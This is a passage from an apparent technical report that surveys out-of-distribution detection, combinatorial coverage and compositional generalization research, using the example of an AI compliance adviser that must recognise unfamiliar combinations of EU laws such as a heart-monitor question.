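The objection also applies to generative models, because a question can be improbable without coming from another distribution. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar cases follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the ordinary distribution perfectly scores cases by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose estimated mean is far below 0, scores higher numbers as less familiar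 and has an AUROC of 0.92. The likelihood ratio between the true distributions ranks cases the same way as the wrong model. No detector can do better than this ratio, but calculating it requires knowing the unfamiliar distribution.

### The case for using them anyway

A score can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what we want to detect, just as a smoke alarm helps people detect fires by measuring particles in the air. The scores take little compute, many work with an existing model, and they can be very effective for detecting inputs that are nothing like the training data.

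OpenOOD separates near from far cases. For models trained on ImageNet, the near cases come from the datasets SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far ones include textures and the natural-history site iNaturalist (*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, 2026). *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) combines a Mahalanobis score with a signal meant for near cases. On three image networks, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 for near cases and 0.92 to 0.95 for far ones. A detector that compares images with text descriptions reached 0.84 on NINCO and 0.97 on textures (*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, 2026).

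Simple changes can also recover some of the performance that Li and colleagues found missing. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every list of features to the same length before measuring distances. On three networks, this rescaling beat ordinary Mahalanobis distance on every dataset and was the best method on average. Unlike choosing the relevant directions, it requires no unfamiliar examples.

Some apparent failures come from bad benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) cleaned 11 common datasets of supposedly unfamiliar images, and the average false-positive rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that one "far" image in a traditional test set was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet photograph, so a detector would have been right to accept it.

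Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, found a more serious mistake in a test with scanned documents, described in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on them and the detector's reference data still included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Plain Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, at 0.937, and reached 0.86 to 0.91 when other document types were left out in turn. These are respectable results for near cases, although document types also tend to differ in layout.

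This is a good reply to the claim that the methods never work, but a weaker one to Li and colleagues, because the problem they describe is worst for near cases, where results remain mediocre even on clean data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* is also a new benchmark for near cases, and the lowest false-positive rate for any tested pairing of a model with one of 21 detectors was 64.4%. In Balachandran's corrected experiments, a supervised classifier that had seen unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

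Choosing a detector from a benchmark is also risky. Across the 17 domains in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average error but failed badly on ImageNet, while the method with the best worst case failed on two other datasets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same image network and found that accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict detection performance. For models that predict the properties of materials, *MOOD* (2026) found that every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance over 264 settings, although declining the most anomalous cases still removed large errors somewhat more often than declining cases at random. A company therefore cannot assume that a detector that works on photographs will work on its own subject.

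### Text

Detectors for text usually start with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a passage. Passages with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so the developer can measure distances between them, as with image features.

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses out-of-distribution detection to find harmful prompts without training on any. Its system, T3, compares new prompts with about 40,000 safe ones, using three embedding models. In each embedding, T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt, extending to that prompt's *k*-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, extending to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside, and what share. Each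 new prompt therefore gets four numbers per embedding, or twelve in all. A model trained only on the numbers for safe prompts then scores how unusual the new prompt's combination is.

The results depend heavily on how different the two kinds of text are:

| Ordinary text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Philosophy, literature or cooking | Often near 1, with nearly all methods |
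| General safe prompts | Toxic and hateful text, six datasets | 0.96–0.99, with T3's better version |
| General safe prompts | Harmful requests disguised as study questions | 0.98, with T3 |
| General safe prompts | XSTest, whose harmful prompts closely resemble safe ones | 0.58–0.68, with T3's two versions |
| Responses that people preferred | Responses that people rejected | About 0.5, with every method |

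In the last row, the preferred and rejected responses sometimes differed by only a word, and the preferred ones also contained a lot of profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the two kinds of text overlap in the embedding, and recommend combining it with a model that reasons about borderline cases.

Even some of the high scores may overstate how well the detectors work. The safe prompts came from instruction datasets, while the harmful text came from other sources, such as tweets, so a detector could get a high AUROC partly by distinguishing tweets from instructions. A test using safe prompts that sound risky was harder. At the threshold where T3 detected 95% of harmful text, it also flagged 22% to 25% of these safe prompts, compared with 2% of safe prompts on its best toxicity benchmark.

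Under T3's formulas, two of the four numbers depend on the other prompts in the batch, so the same question could trigger a flag one day and not the next because colleagues asked different questions. A company that has to explain its compliance decisions would need to use the same comparison batch every time.

Balachandran's test with newsgroup posts is closer to an uncovered interaction. The model trained on posts from various discussion groups, but not the one on Mac hardware. No unsupervised detector had an AUROC above 0.60 for recognising Mac posts, and the worst had 0.51. A supervised classifier reached 0.88, so the signals did contain relevant information. The Mac posts were probably hard to recognise because the collection also includes a PC hardware group with similar vocabulary.

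A detector that averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a passage can miss a short but decisive phrase, such as "our partner laboratory" in a long question. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a method that uses information about individual tokens. The false-positive rate fell from 27.84% to 4.67% for a model trained to summarise news, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% for one trained to translate from English to French.

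Researchers disagree about whether further training on ordinary cases improves detection. Yang and colleagues summarise a study of LLaMA language models in which it did. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training broke up the natural clusters of embeddings, and unfamiliar passages became harder to detect because they fell in the gaps. A company that trains a model on its own compliance memos could therefore make detection better or worse. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) warns that scores from a language model's internal activity can reverse, so that unfamiliar text looks more familiar than ordinary text. It recommends testing a detector on representative tasks before using it.

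### Domain certification

*Domain certification* restricts a model's answers, whereas detectors like T3 usually check the question. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use it to put a mathematical limit on a model's chance of producing a given text outside its permitted domain, whatever the user types.

Their method uses two models. A capable general model, *L*, proposes an answer *y* to the question *x*. A smaller guide model, *G*, trained only on text from the permitted domain, calculates how probable the answer is without seeing the question. The system accepts the answer if

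log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*

where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *k* is a threshold that the developer chooses. Otherwise it tries again, up to *T* times, and then abstains.

Emde and colleagues illustrate this with an in-domain answer to which *L* assigns a probability of 0.1 per token and *G* assigns 0.05. The ratio is 2 for each token, so its base-2 logarithm is 1. For an out-of-domain answer, *L* still assigns 0.1 per token but *G* assigns 0.01, so the ratio is 10 and its logarithm is about 3.3. A threshold of *k* = 2 accepts the first answer and rejects the second.

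The guarantee is that, for every possible question, the probability that the system gives the answer *y* is at most

2^(*kN*) × *T* × *G*(*y*)

With *k* = 2 and a single attempt, the limit for a ten-token version of the out-of-domain answer is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. A clever prompt might make *L* almost certain to produce that answer, but it cannot change *G*, which does not receive the prompt as input.

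The limit applies to each answer separately. There are too many forbidden answers to add up all their limits in practice, so Emde and colleagues report the highest limit in a finite test set of forbidden answers. They tried the method on Shakespeare, computer-science news and medical questions.

The method would probably not flag a question that combines two permitted domains, although this is an inference from the formula and has not been tested experimentally. Suppose the developer trains *G* on texts about medical devices and texts about the Cyber Resilience Act, but none that discuss both. The manufacturer asks whether its heart monitor can use the AI Act's cybersecurity shortcut. The wrong answer, "Yes, if the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions", is a typical sentence about the Cyber Resilience Act. *G* does not receive the question as input, so the fact that it was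 about a medical device does not lower the probability *G* assigns to the sentence.

The correct answer is that medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Because it mixes vocabulary from both domains, *G* may well assign it a lower probability than the wrong answer. The difference might be too small to affect the decision. For example, if 95 tokens of a 100-token answer have a ratio of 2 and the five that connect the two domains have a ratio of 100, the average logarithm is 1.28, which is below the threshold of 2. But if the developer chose a stricter threshold to catch unusual combinations, the system might reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one.

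### The heart-monitor question

None of these experiments used compliance questions, so applying their results to the heart monitor is also an inference. The example is again the question about the cybersecurity shortcut, treated as an uncovered interaction.

The highest class probability would likely not reveal the problem. Most of the manufacturer's question resembles questions whose answer was "yes", so the model could give "yes" a probability of 98%. The energy score would also look normal if the familiar words produced large logits. This would be similar to the network's error when it confidently labelled some dogs as trucks.

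A generative model might assign a slightly low probability to "heart monitor" and "Cyber Resilience Act" appearing in the same question. But the rest of the wording is ordinary, and a few improbable tokens have little effect on an average over the whole question. A likelihood ratio would help only if the second model assigned the combination a higher probability than the first did.

Feature distance is more likely to flag the joint question. Suppose that the questions about devices and the questions about the Cyber Resilience Act form two round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 on each of two features, and that the joint question lies halfway between them. If the cluster centres are 8 units apart, the joint question has a *d*² of 16. Only about 5% of ordinary questions have a *d*² above 6, so the detector would easily flag the joint question. If the centres are 4 units apart, its *d*²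 is 4 and the detector would miss it.

Even in the favourable case, the detector would measure the combination of topics rather than the legal interaction. A joint question in which the duties simply add up could lie at the same midpoint, and the detector would flag it too. The developer might then add harmless joint questions to the training data to reduce false alarms. This would fill the gap between the clusters, and the question about the shortcut would start to look ordinary.

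A company could test this cheaply before relying on a detector. Lawyers would write pairs of questions that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the product is a medical device or falls under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the two versions get nearly the same score, no threshold will separate them. If their features still differ, a classifier trained on labelled joint questions might do better, as it did with the Mac posts. The company would then need to test the classifier on interactions that the lawyers had left out of the training set, since a classifier that has learned some interactions may still miss others.

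## Experiments on missing combinations of familiar parts

A question can combine familiar domains in a new way and still get a normal confidence or distance score. A more direct method is to record which domains appear in each training case, then check whether any case combines the domains in a new question. Software testers have long counted combinations this way because a program may fail only when two or three particular settings occur together.

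### Counting combinations

Testers call anything that can vary a *factor*. A phone's language and screen size are factors, for example, and "Greek on a small screen" is a two-way combination of their values. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of valid combinations of *t* factor values that a dataset *D* contains:

CC*ₜ*(*D*) = |*Dₜ*| / |*Uₜ*|

*Dₜ* is the set of these combinations in the dataset, *Uₜ* is the set of all valid ones, and the bars mean "the number of".

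This measure requires a list of everything that could occur. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. *Set difference combinatorial coverage* is the share of combinations in the new data *N* that are absent from the training data *T*:

SDCC*ₜ*(*N*, *T*) = |*Nₜ* \ *Tₜ*| / |*Nₜ*|

*Nₜ* \ *Tₜ* is the set of combinations that appear in the new data but not in the training data. The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the new data and 1 if they contain none.

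Suppose the heart monitor's manufacturer asks whether it may send patient recordings, its diagnostic model and its encryption software to a laboratory abroad. The question involves all four domains. The adviser's training cases cover device law with data protection, AI law with data protection, data protection with export control, and device law with AI law. Counting only combinations of domains that are present gives these results:

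| Size of combination | In the question | Missing from the training cases | SDCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single domains | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Triples | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The missing pairs are device law with export control and AI law with export control. Listing them is more useful than giving a distance score, because the company can see which specialists need to talk to each other. Triples are less informative because no training case has more than two domains, so every question with three or more domains will have an SDCC of 1 for triples.

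The original formula also treats the absence of a domain as a value, so a detector that flags missing pairs would flag even a simple question about device law alone. That question would contain the pair "no AI law, no data protection", which is missing from the training cases because all four involve at least one of those domains.

A missing pair does not show that the two domains interact, because counting cannot determine γ in the two-domain derivation. A missing triple may also be harmless. Suppose the training data contain cases where the Cyber Resilience Act provides the AI Act's cybersecurity shortcut, and cases where a medical device falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Asking whether the heart monitor can use the shortcut combines all three laws for the first time, but the system could work out the answer from the two pairs.

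### Missing pairs and classification errors

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested whether missing pairs of factor values predict errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether that digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map. To make the map, they trained a second network to compress images, reduced its output to two dimensions, and divided the result into 25 squares. The four factors give each image six pairs of values.

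| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | New pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from new images | Accuracy if no pair is missing | Accuracy if a pair is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

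At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a missing pair. Cody and colleagues present this as a rebuttal to critics who claimed that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs.

However, the share of pairs in the new images that were absent from training barely changed as accuracy collapsed. Only the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the new images, rose steadily. A company could use this measure to compare this month's questions with its training data, but it would not help to judge a single question. The manufacturer's four-domain question contains all four training pairs, so it scores 0, the same as a perfectly familiar question. A question about device law alone contains none of them and scores 1.

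At a rotation of 30°, flagging every image with a missing pair would also have caught only about 7% of the network's errors. Of the 10,000 images, 375 had a missing pair, and the network got about 184 of those wrong. It also got about 2,310 of the other images wrong. At 90°, flagging missing pairs would have caught about a third of the errors.

A more basic problem with using these factors in practice is that two of them, the digit and whether it has a loop, come from the correct answer. For example, a rotated 7 might land in a region of the map that contains upright 2s but no upright 7s. The pair "digit 7, this region" is then missing, but nobody can know that without knowing that the image shows a 7. The equivalent in compliance would be having to know whether a practice is lawful before deciding whether to flag the question about it. Domain labels do not have this problem, because a lawyer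 can often tell which laws a question involves without knowing the answer.

The results also depended on the choice of factors. Without the map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation barely affects the other three factors. They also tried counting every image in a region as uncovered if any image there had a missing pair. This made the difference in accuracy between covered and uncovered images much smaller, and at 75° and 90° the network did slightly better on the images counted as uncovered.

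In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tried to make coverage less dependent on the original factors. *Metric learning* transforms a dataset's features so that cases with different labels are further apart. In compliance, it might separate questions about Class I devices from nearly identical ones about Class IIa devices. Cody and Freeman used six datasets of 178 to 3,810 cases each, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They divided each continuous feature into five groups and trained three kinds of classifier. Then they compared the reverse measure for correctly classified test cases with the reverse measure for misclassified ones, and treated a bigger gap as better anticipation of errors.

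Cody and Freeman made 18 comparisons, one for each pairing of a dataset with a combination size from two to four. The best of three metric-learning methods increased the gap in 10 comparisons, made no significant difference in five, and reduced it in three, all with the rice data. These results probably overstate the benefit of metric learning, because Cody and Freeman picked the best method separately for each comparison and fitted the transformations to all the data, including the correct labels of the test cases.

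The gap may also be partly an artefact of group size. One classifier was right about 85% of the time on the wine data, which means about 31 correct and five incorrect cases in a test set of 36. Each wine has 13 features and therefore 78 pairs, so the five misclassified wines can contain at most 390 different pairs, while the 31 others can contain many more. More of the training pairs will therefore tend to be absent from the smaller group even if the errors are random. Cody and Freeman report that the gap tends to grow as accuracy rises, as one would expect if group size were responsible. Comparing random samples of correct and incorrect cases of equal size would help rule this out.

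### Choosing and labelling the factors

What full coverage means depends on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about images, gives an example. If testers treat each altered version of an image as one value of a single factor, and do the same for the text, covering all pairs means testing every image version with every text version. If they make the kind of alteration and its strength separate factors, they can cover all pairs with fewer tests, but they skip some combinations of all the factors.

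The same thing happens with the heart monitor. If the factor is simply "device law applies", one training case involving a Class IIa device and the AI Act covers that pair of domains for every medical device. But the answer may be different for a Class I device, which is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. A question from the heart monitor's manufacturer would have an SDCC of 0 but could still contain an uncovered interaction, because the system has only seen the pair under different facts.

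More detailed factors help with this but increase the number of combinations. Twenty domains have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Splitting each domain into five topics would produce 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples from the resulting 100 topics, and would raise the false-positive rate.

Testers deal with large numbers of combinations by putting several into each test. If there are 20 domains and each question involves four, a question covers six pairs. Each domain must appear with 19 others, three at a time, so it needs at least seven questions. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 20 × 7 / 4 = 35 questions, compared with 190 if each pair had its own. A team of lawyers could manage that many, but they would have to find realistic products to which such unusual groups of laws apply. If the system got a question wrong, they would also have to work out which pair was responsible.

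*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) points out that covering pairs leaves larger combinations untested. Software testers accept this because experience suggests that most faults involve only two to four components. *TestifAI* (2026) describes this as an assumption of the method and adds that coverage methods do not try to predict how interactions change a model's behaviour. The assumption may not hold for laws. The manufacturer's plan to send health data abroad for bias testing involves at least the AI Act and the GDPR, and possibly export control.

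Some labelling errors make a question look more familiar than it is. If the system misses export control in the manufacturer's question, it finds three domains and three pairs, all of which appear in the training cases. The share of missing pairs falls from 2/6 to 0/3, and a detector that checks pairs does not flag the question. If the system recognises each domain correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will find all four domains in about 81% of four-domain questions.

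The closest parallel in image testing is probably LV-CIT, a method for testing classifiers that give an image several labels at once. It generates tests that cover every combination of a chosen number of label values, according to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025). Compliance questions can likewise have several domain labels at once.

Checking only whether a pair appears also ignores how often it appears. By that measure, one memo about AI law and export control covers the pair as well as 1,000 memos. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, lists measures of how often combinations appear as well as whether they appear. A developer could require, say, at least 20 training cases before treating a pair as familiar, but would need to test any such threshold.

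Missing combinations can also help a company decide which questions its lawyers should answer next. The algorithm in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) gives each unlabelled case 1/*t* points for every missing combination of size *t* it contains, up to size six. The manufacturer's question would get 2 × 1/2 for the pairs, 4 × 1/3 for the triples and 1/4 for the combination of all four, or about 2.6 points. A question about only device law and export control would get 0.5.

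On six datasets, multiplying this score by the model's uncertainty worked best in six trials, compared with seven for the leading standard method, so the score was competitive but not clearly better. Using coverage to choose questions for labeling may be safer than using it for flagging, since selecting a harmless combination wastes only the time it takes to label one question.

### Detectors that learn which parts belong together

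Some image detectors learn parts and their usual combinations from data, so nobody has to label every case. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CoOD. A language model first lists the visible parts of each known category, such as the body and handle of a basket. CoOD then finds these parts in a new image and checks how well each one matches its description. It can distinguish a bucket from a basket by the texture of its body.

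CoOD computes a second score for the arrangement of the parts. It matches points on the parts with points in stored images of ordinary cases, then looks for a simple geometric transformation, such as a rotation or stretch, that aligns the two sets. Like a basket, a cup has a body and a handle, but its handle is in a different place, so the fit is poor. The final score is a weighted sum of the two scores.

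Liu and colleagues tested this on two kinds of unusual arrangement:

| Test | AUROC of CoOD | AUROC of most other detectors | Unfamiliar images that CoOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real categories that share parts but arrange them differently | 0.75 | 0.51–0.70 | 67% |
| Generated images with a part in an impossible position | 0.94 | 0.50–0.60 | 46% |

The last column uses a threshold at which CoOD accepts 95% of ordinary images. Even on the generated images, where its AUROC was high, it accepted nearly half of the unfamiliar ones.

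The first row is probably the better guide to uncovered interactions, because it uses real objects. The generated images came from prompts for a "surreal industrial design prototype", so they may also differ from ordinary photographs in style. A faster version of CoOD, which neither locates the parts nor checks their arrangement, still had an AUROC of 0.81 on these images, but only 0.65 on the real categories. CoOD detected unfamiliar bird species with an AUROC of 0.95, while the other detectors using the same image model reached at most 0.78. For the birds, the clue was usually the appearance of a part, such as the plumage, rather than its position.

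*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes another detector, OCO, which stores the combinations of objects that appear in its training images. It divides each image into six "slots" and assigns a known category to each. If four slots look like a dog and two like a cat, OCO stores the combination "dog 4, cat 2". For a new image, it uses one of three scores, depending on whether all the slots have the same category, the combination is already stored, or the combination is not stored.

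OCO's average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets was 0.860 with one image model and 0.878 with another, compared with 0.839 and 0.870 for the best competing detectors. On SSB-hard, the harder of the two near-OOD datasets, OCO scored slightly higher than the best competitor with the first model (0.732 against 0.721) but lower with the second (0.721 against 0.762).

An experiment with 200 image categories suggests that stored combinations explain only part of the improvement. Training the slots to reconstruct the image raised the average AUROC from 0.908 to 0.928, and adding the co-occurrence scores raised it to 0.937. Without the reconstruction training, the co-occurrence scores made detection worse. Performance also fell sharply with more than six slots.

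The unfamiliar images contained new kinds of object, so these results do not show that OCO can detect familiar objects in new combinations. OCO labels each part of a new object with the nearest known category, and those labels may form a strange combination. About 68% of far-OOD images had combinations that were not in the store. Near-OOD images were more likely to produce stored combinations because their parts resemble known categories. OCO can also mislabel parts of ordinary images. In one photograph of a kelpie, a breed of dog, it labelled the background as a slug and a stick insect.

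Storing known combinations should carry over to text quite easily. A system could identify the domains in each training question, store the sets it finds, and look up the set for each new question. But copying OCO's scores could make the system miss new combinations. When a combination is not in the store, OCO uses its highest confidence in any single part, and treats high confidence as a sign that the image is ordinary. A text version that was 98% confident that the manufacturer's question involves device law would probably accept the question despite the new combination. The developer would have to flag unseen combinations directly.

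CoOD's arrangement score has no obvious equivalent in text. Moving a handle changes an object, but moving a clause may leave a legal question unchanged, while adding "not" can reverse it. The relations that matter in law are those between rules, such as when one rule overrides another or a status under one law triggers a duty under a second. A text detector would need to represent those relations or check whether the retrieved rules include the link from one rule to the other.

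### Do models fail on unseen combinations?

Flagging new combinations is worthwhile only if models are more likely to get them wrong. Researchers study how well models handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called *compositional generalization*.

Older language systems often handled new combinations of familiar parts badly. *Finding needles in a haystack* (2021) gives the example of a virtual assistant trained on "Show me Thai restaurants that allow pets" and "How many hotels are there in Tokyo", which might fail on "How many hotels in Tokyo allow pets?". The paper tested a system that converts requests into database programs. Its accuracy was 81.2% on familiar program structures and 20.1% on unseen ones. Adding a million random artificial examples raised accuracy on unseen structures to only 37.7%, while 5,000 examples with deliberately varied structures raised it to over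 40%.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained generators on some combinations of visual features and tested them on others. Every individual value appeared in the training data, so failures on held-out pairs within the range of training values could not come from an unfamiliar value. The number of distinct combinations in the training data mattered more than the total number of images. For a compliance system, this suggests that ten questions on each of 20 pairs of domains may be more useful than 200 questions on one pair.

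Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, ran a smaller and more tightly controlled test. A model is given a coloured shape on a grid and an instruction to move or rotate it, and has to produce the resulting grid. Each version of the task has two shapes, two colours and two actions, which makes eight combinations. The models were trained on four of these. Three of the others differed from the closest training combination in one respect (shape, colour or action), and the last differed in two. The size and position of the shape varied at random throughout.

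Three standard kinds of network failed on the new combinations, and so did a network designed to represent separate objects. One of the two networks that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis built themselves had an extra built-in assumption that suited one version of the task, and it was almost perfect on that version. But when they examined its internal features, they found that it had not learned reusable representations of the parts. Its success came from the assumption, which made it worse on the version that the assumption did not suit.

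This matters for testing as well as training. A compliance adviser that combines the duties under each law by adding them up will do very well on new pairs of domains where that method is correct, but it will fail on pairs in which one rule overrides another. A good score on held-out combinations is therefore reassuring only if those combinations include different kinds of interaction between rules.

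The networks in that experiment had about four to six million parameters and were trained from scratch, so the result may not apply to large language models. But large pretrained models can have related problems. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent work in which robot-control models struggled to combine skills they had already learned.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) is more relevant to an AI adviser. It trained language models on basic skills for building data structures, then tested them on harder tasks. One task was to build a KD-tree, which organises points by their position in several dimensions. This requires splitting the points along a chosen dimension, which the basic training did not include. The training did not transfer strongly to such tasks. It also brought only modest gains on problems described realistically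 instead of in formal notation. The paper concludes that transfer is difficult when a model needs a new operation as well as the skills it already has.

Cross-domain questions can also require new operations. A model can combine the duties under two laws using familiar skills, but to decide whether Annex I or Annex III of the AI Act prevails, it needs a rule about precedence, which it might know only from official guidance.

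### How often two concepts appear together

With large pretrained models, a pair of concepts is often rare rather than completely absent. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, studied whether rare pairs cause errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million images with captions, and calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of each pair:

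PMI = log( *p*(*c*₁, *c*₂) / (*p*(*c*₁) × *p*(*c*₂)) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that, of 10,000 legal documents, 2,000 mention device law and 500 mention export control. If the two were independent, about 100 documents would mention both. If only five do, the ratio of actual to expected documents is 0.05, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −3. PMI can be low even when both concepts are common, so it separates the effect of a rare pair from the effect of rare individual concepts.

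Qu and Xie then generated 200,000 images that each showed a familiar ImageNet object with another object. CLIP had to identify the ImageNet object. It was about 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Such a high correlation must describe average accuracy over groups of images, because CLIP is either right or wrong about a single image, so it doesn't mean that PMI could predict nearly every error. The 14-point gap is a better guide to what a detector based on PMI could achieve.

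An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would also make them harder to recognise. Qu and Xie found that the generated images looked realistic. They also ran a test with real photographs, pasting a picture of another object over at most 10% of each one. The gap between high and low PMI was still 10 points, though the correlation fell to 0.75.

Larger models helped only slightly. The gap on generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest. Further training on edited photographs reduced the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to one, but made little difference on the generated images. A company that trains its adviser on joint questions written by lawyers could likewise see good results on more questions from those lawyers but little improvement on messages from engineers.

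The effect also appeared in LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images. Its accuracy on two sets of questions about images correlated with PMI (0.70 and 0.62). LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when the concepts in a question often appeared together, whatever the right answer was. The equivalent error in compliance would be to say that the heart monitor qualifies for the cybersecurity shortcut because the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act often appear in the same article.

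Qu and Xie found similar results for a version of LLaVA that uses OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI has not published the training data for that component, but counts from LAION-400M were apparently a good enough substitute. A company that uses a closed language model might likewise use public legal texts to estimate how often legal pairs occur, although this would first need testing on legal questions.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested CLIP models on finding the photograph that matches a caption and the caption that matches a photograph. For each model, they selected examples whose objects had all appeared in its training data, but never all together. The models did about as well on these examples as on familiar combinations when searching for photographs,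 and slightly worse when searching for captions.

Wiedemer and colleagues could predict performance from the geometric mean of the individual objects' frequencies. If one object appears in 10,000 training examples and another in 100, the geometric mean is √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000. Making the rare object four times as common doubles the mean. They therefore advise developers to balance how often individual objects appear, and do not mention needing examples of every pair.

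The disagreement arises partly because the studies define "unfamiliar" differently. In Wiedemer and colleagues' study, a combination is new if the complete set of objects never appeared together, even if every pair within it did. By this definition, the manufacturer's four-domain question is new, although the training cases include four of its six pairs. They also counted an object as present in a training image only if it appeared in both the caption and the output of an image-tagging program. A photograph of a dog beside a lamp, captioned "my dog", would not count as containing both objects, so the models' training data probably included some of the "new" combinations.

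The tasks also differ. Wiedemer and colleagues explain that a search engine could find a picture of two objects by searching for one and then filtering the results for the other, without accounting for any interaction between them. Qu and Xie's task required CLIP to identify one object despite the presence of another. CLIP could miss an object it would otherwise recognise if the two rarely appeared together.

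In both tasks, the correct label for an object, such as a broom, stays the same whatever is next to it. In a cross-domain legal interaction, the combination changes the correct answer, so a model could recognise every domain perfectly and still get it wrong. The image experiments may therefore underestimate the problem in compliance. On the other hand, CLIP and LLaVA are much smaller and older than current language models, which can read the text of a law and reason about it before they answer.

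The two studies would lead a developer to collect different data. If the frequency of individual concepts limits performance, the developer of the heart-monitor adviser mainly needs more material on export control. If the frequency of pairs matters, the developer needs documents that discuss export control together with medical devices or AI. If the rule for an interaction appears only in joint guidance, more export-control memos would not be enough.

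## Experiments on whether language models decline to answer

For most leading language models, only the developer can count how often a pair of legal concepts appears in the training data to find out whether it is rare. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

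Publishing the training data would not entirely solve the problem, because a training set can contain trillions of tokens, as *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) mentions. According to the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), there is little research on OOD detection for such models mainly because it is hard to define what they have not seen.

Two methods partly solve this problem. Researchers can test a model on text from after its training data ends, as *LUNA* (2023) describes. For example, a model whose data ends in mid-2025 cannot have been trained on Article 4a of the AI Act, because the EU added it in 2026. But this model lacks the rule itself, so we could not learn from its mistakes how it handles a new combination of rules it has learned. Researchers can also try to infer from a model's output whether its training data included a particular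 text. To confirm this way that the data did not cover an interaction between rules, they would have to rule out every text that might explain the interaction.

Most experiments therefore test whether a model declines to answer when it can't answer correctly, rather than whether it recognises a new combination. A company may care more about the first ability anyway.

### Signals of uncertainty

The signal that takes the least compute to obtain is the probability a model assigns to each token it generates. These probabilities can be combined into a score for the whole answer by taking their geometric mean. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and the geometric mean is its cube root, 0.6.

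This score can fail completely. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often assign a probability above 0.999 to every token of a short answer, even when the answer is wrong. Some companies also do not give customers access to these probabilities.

*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement among several answers to the same question. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

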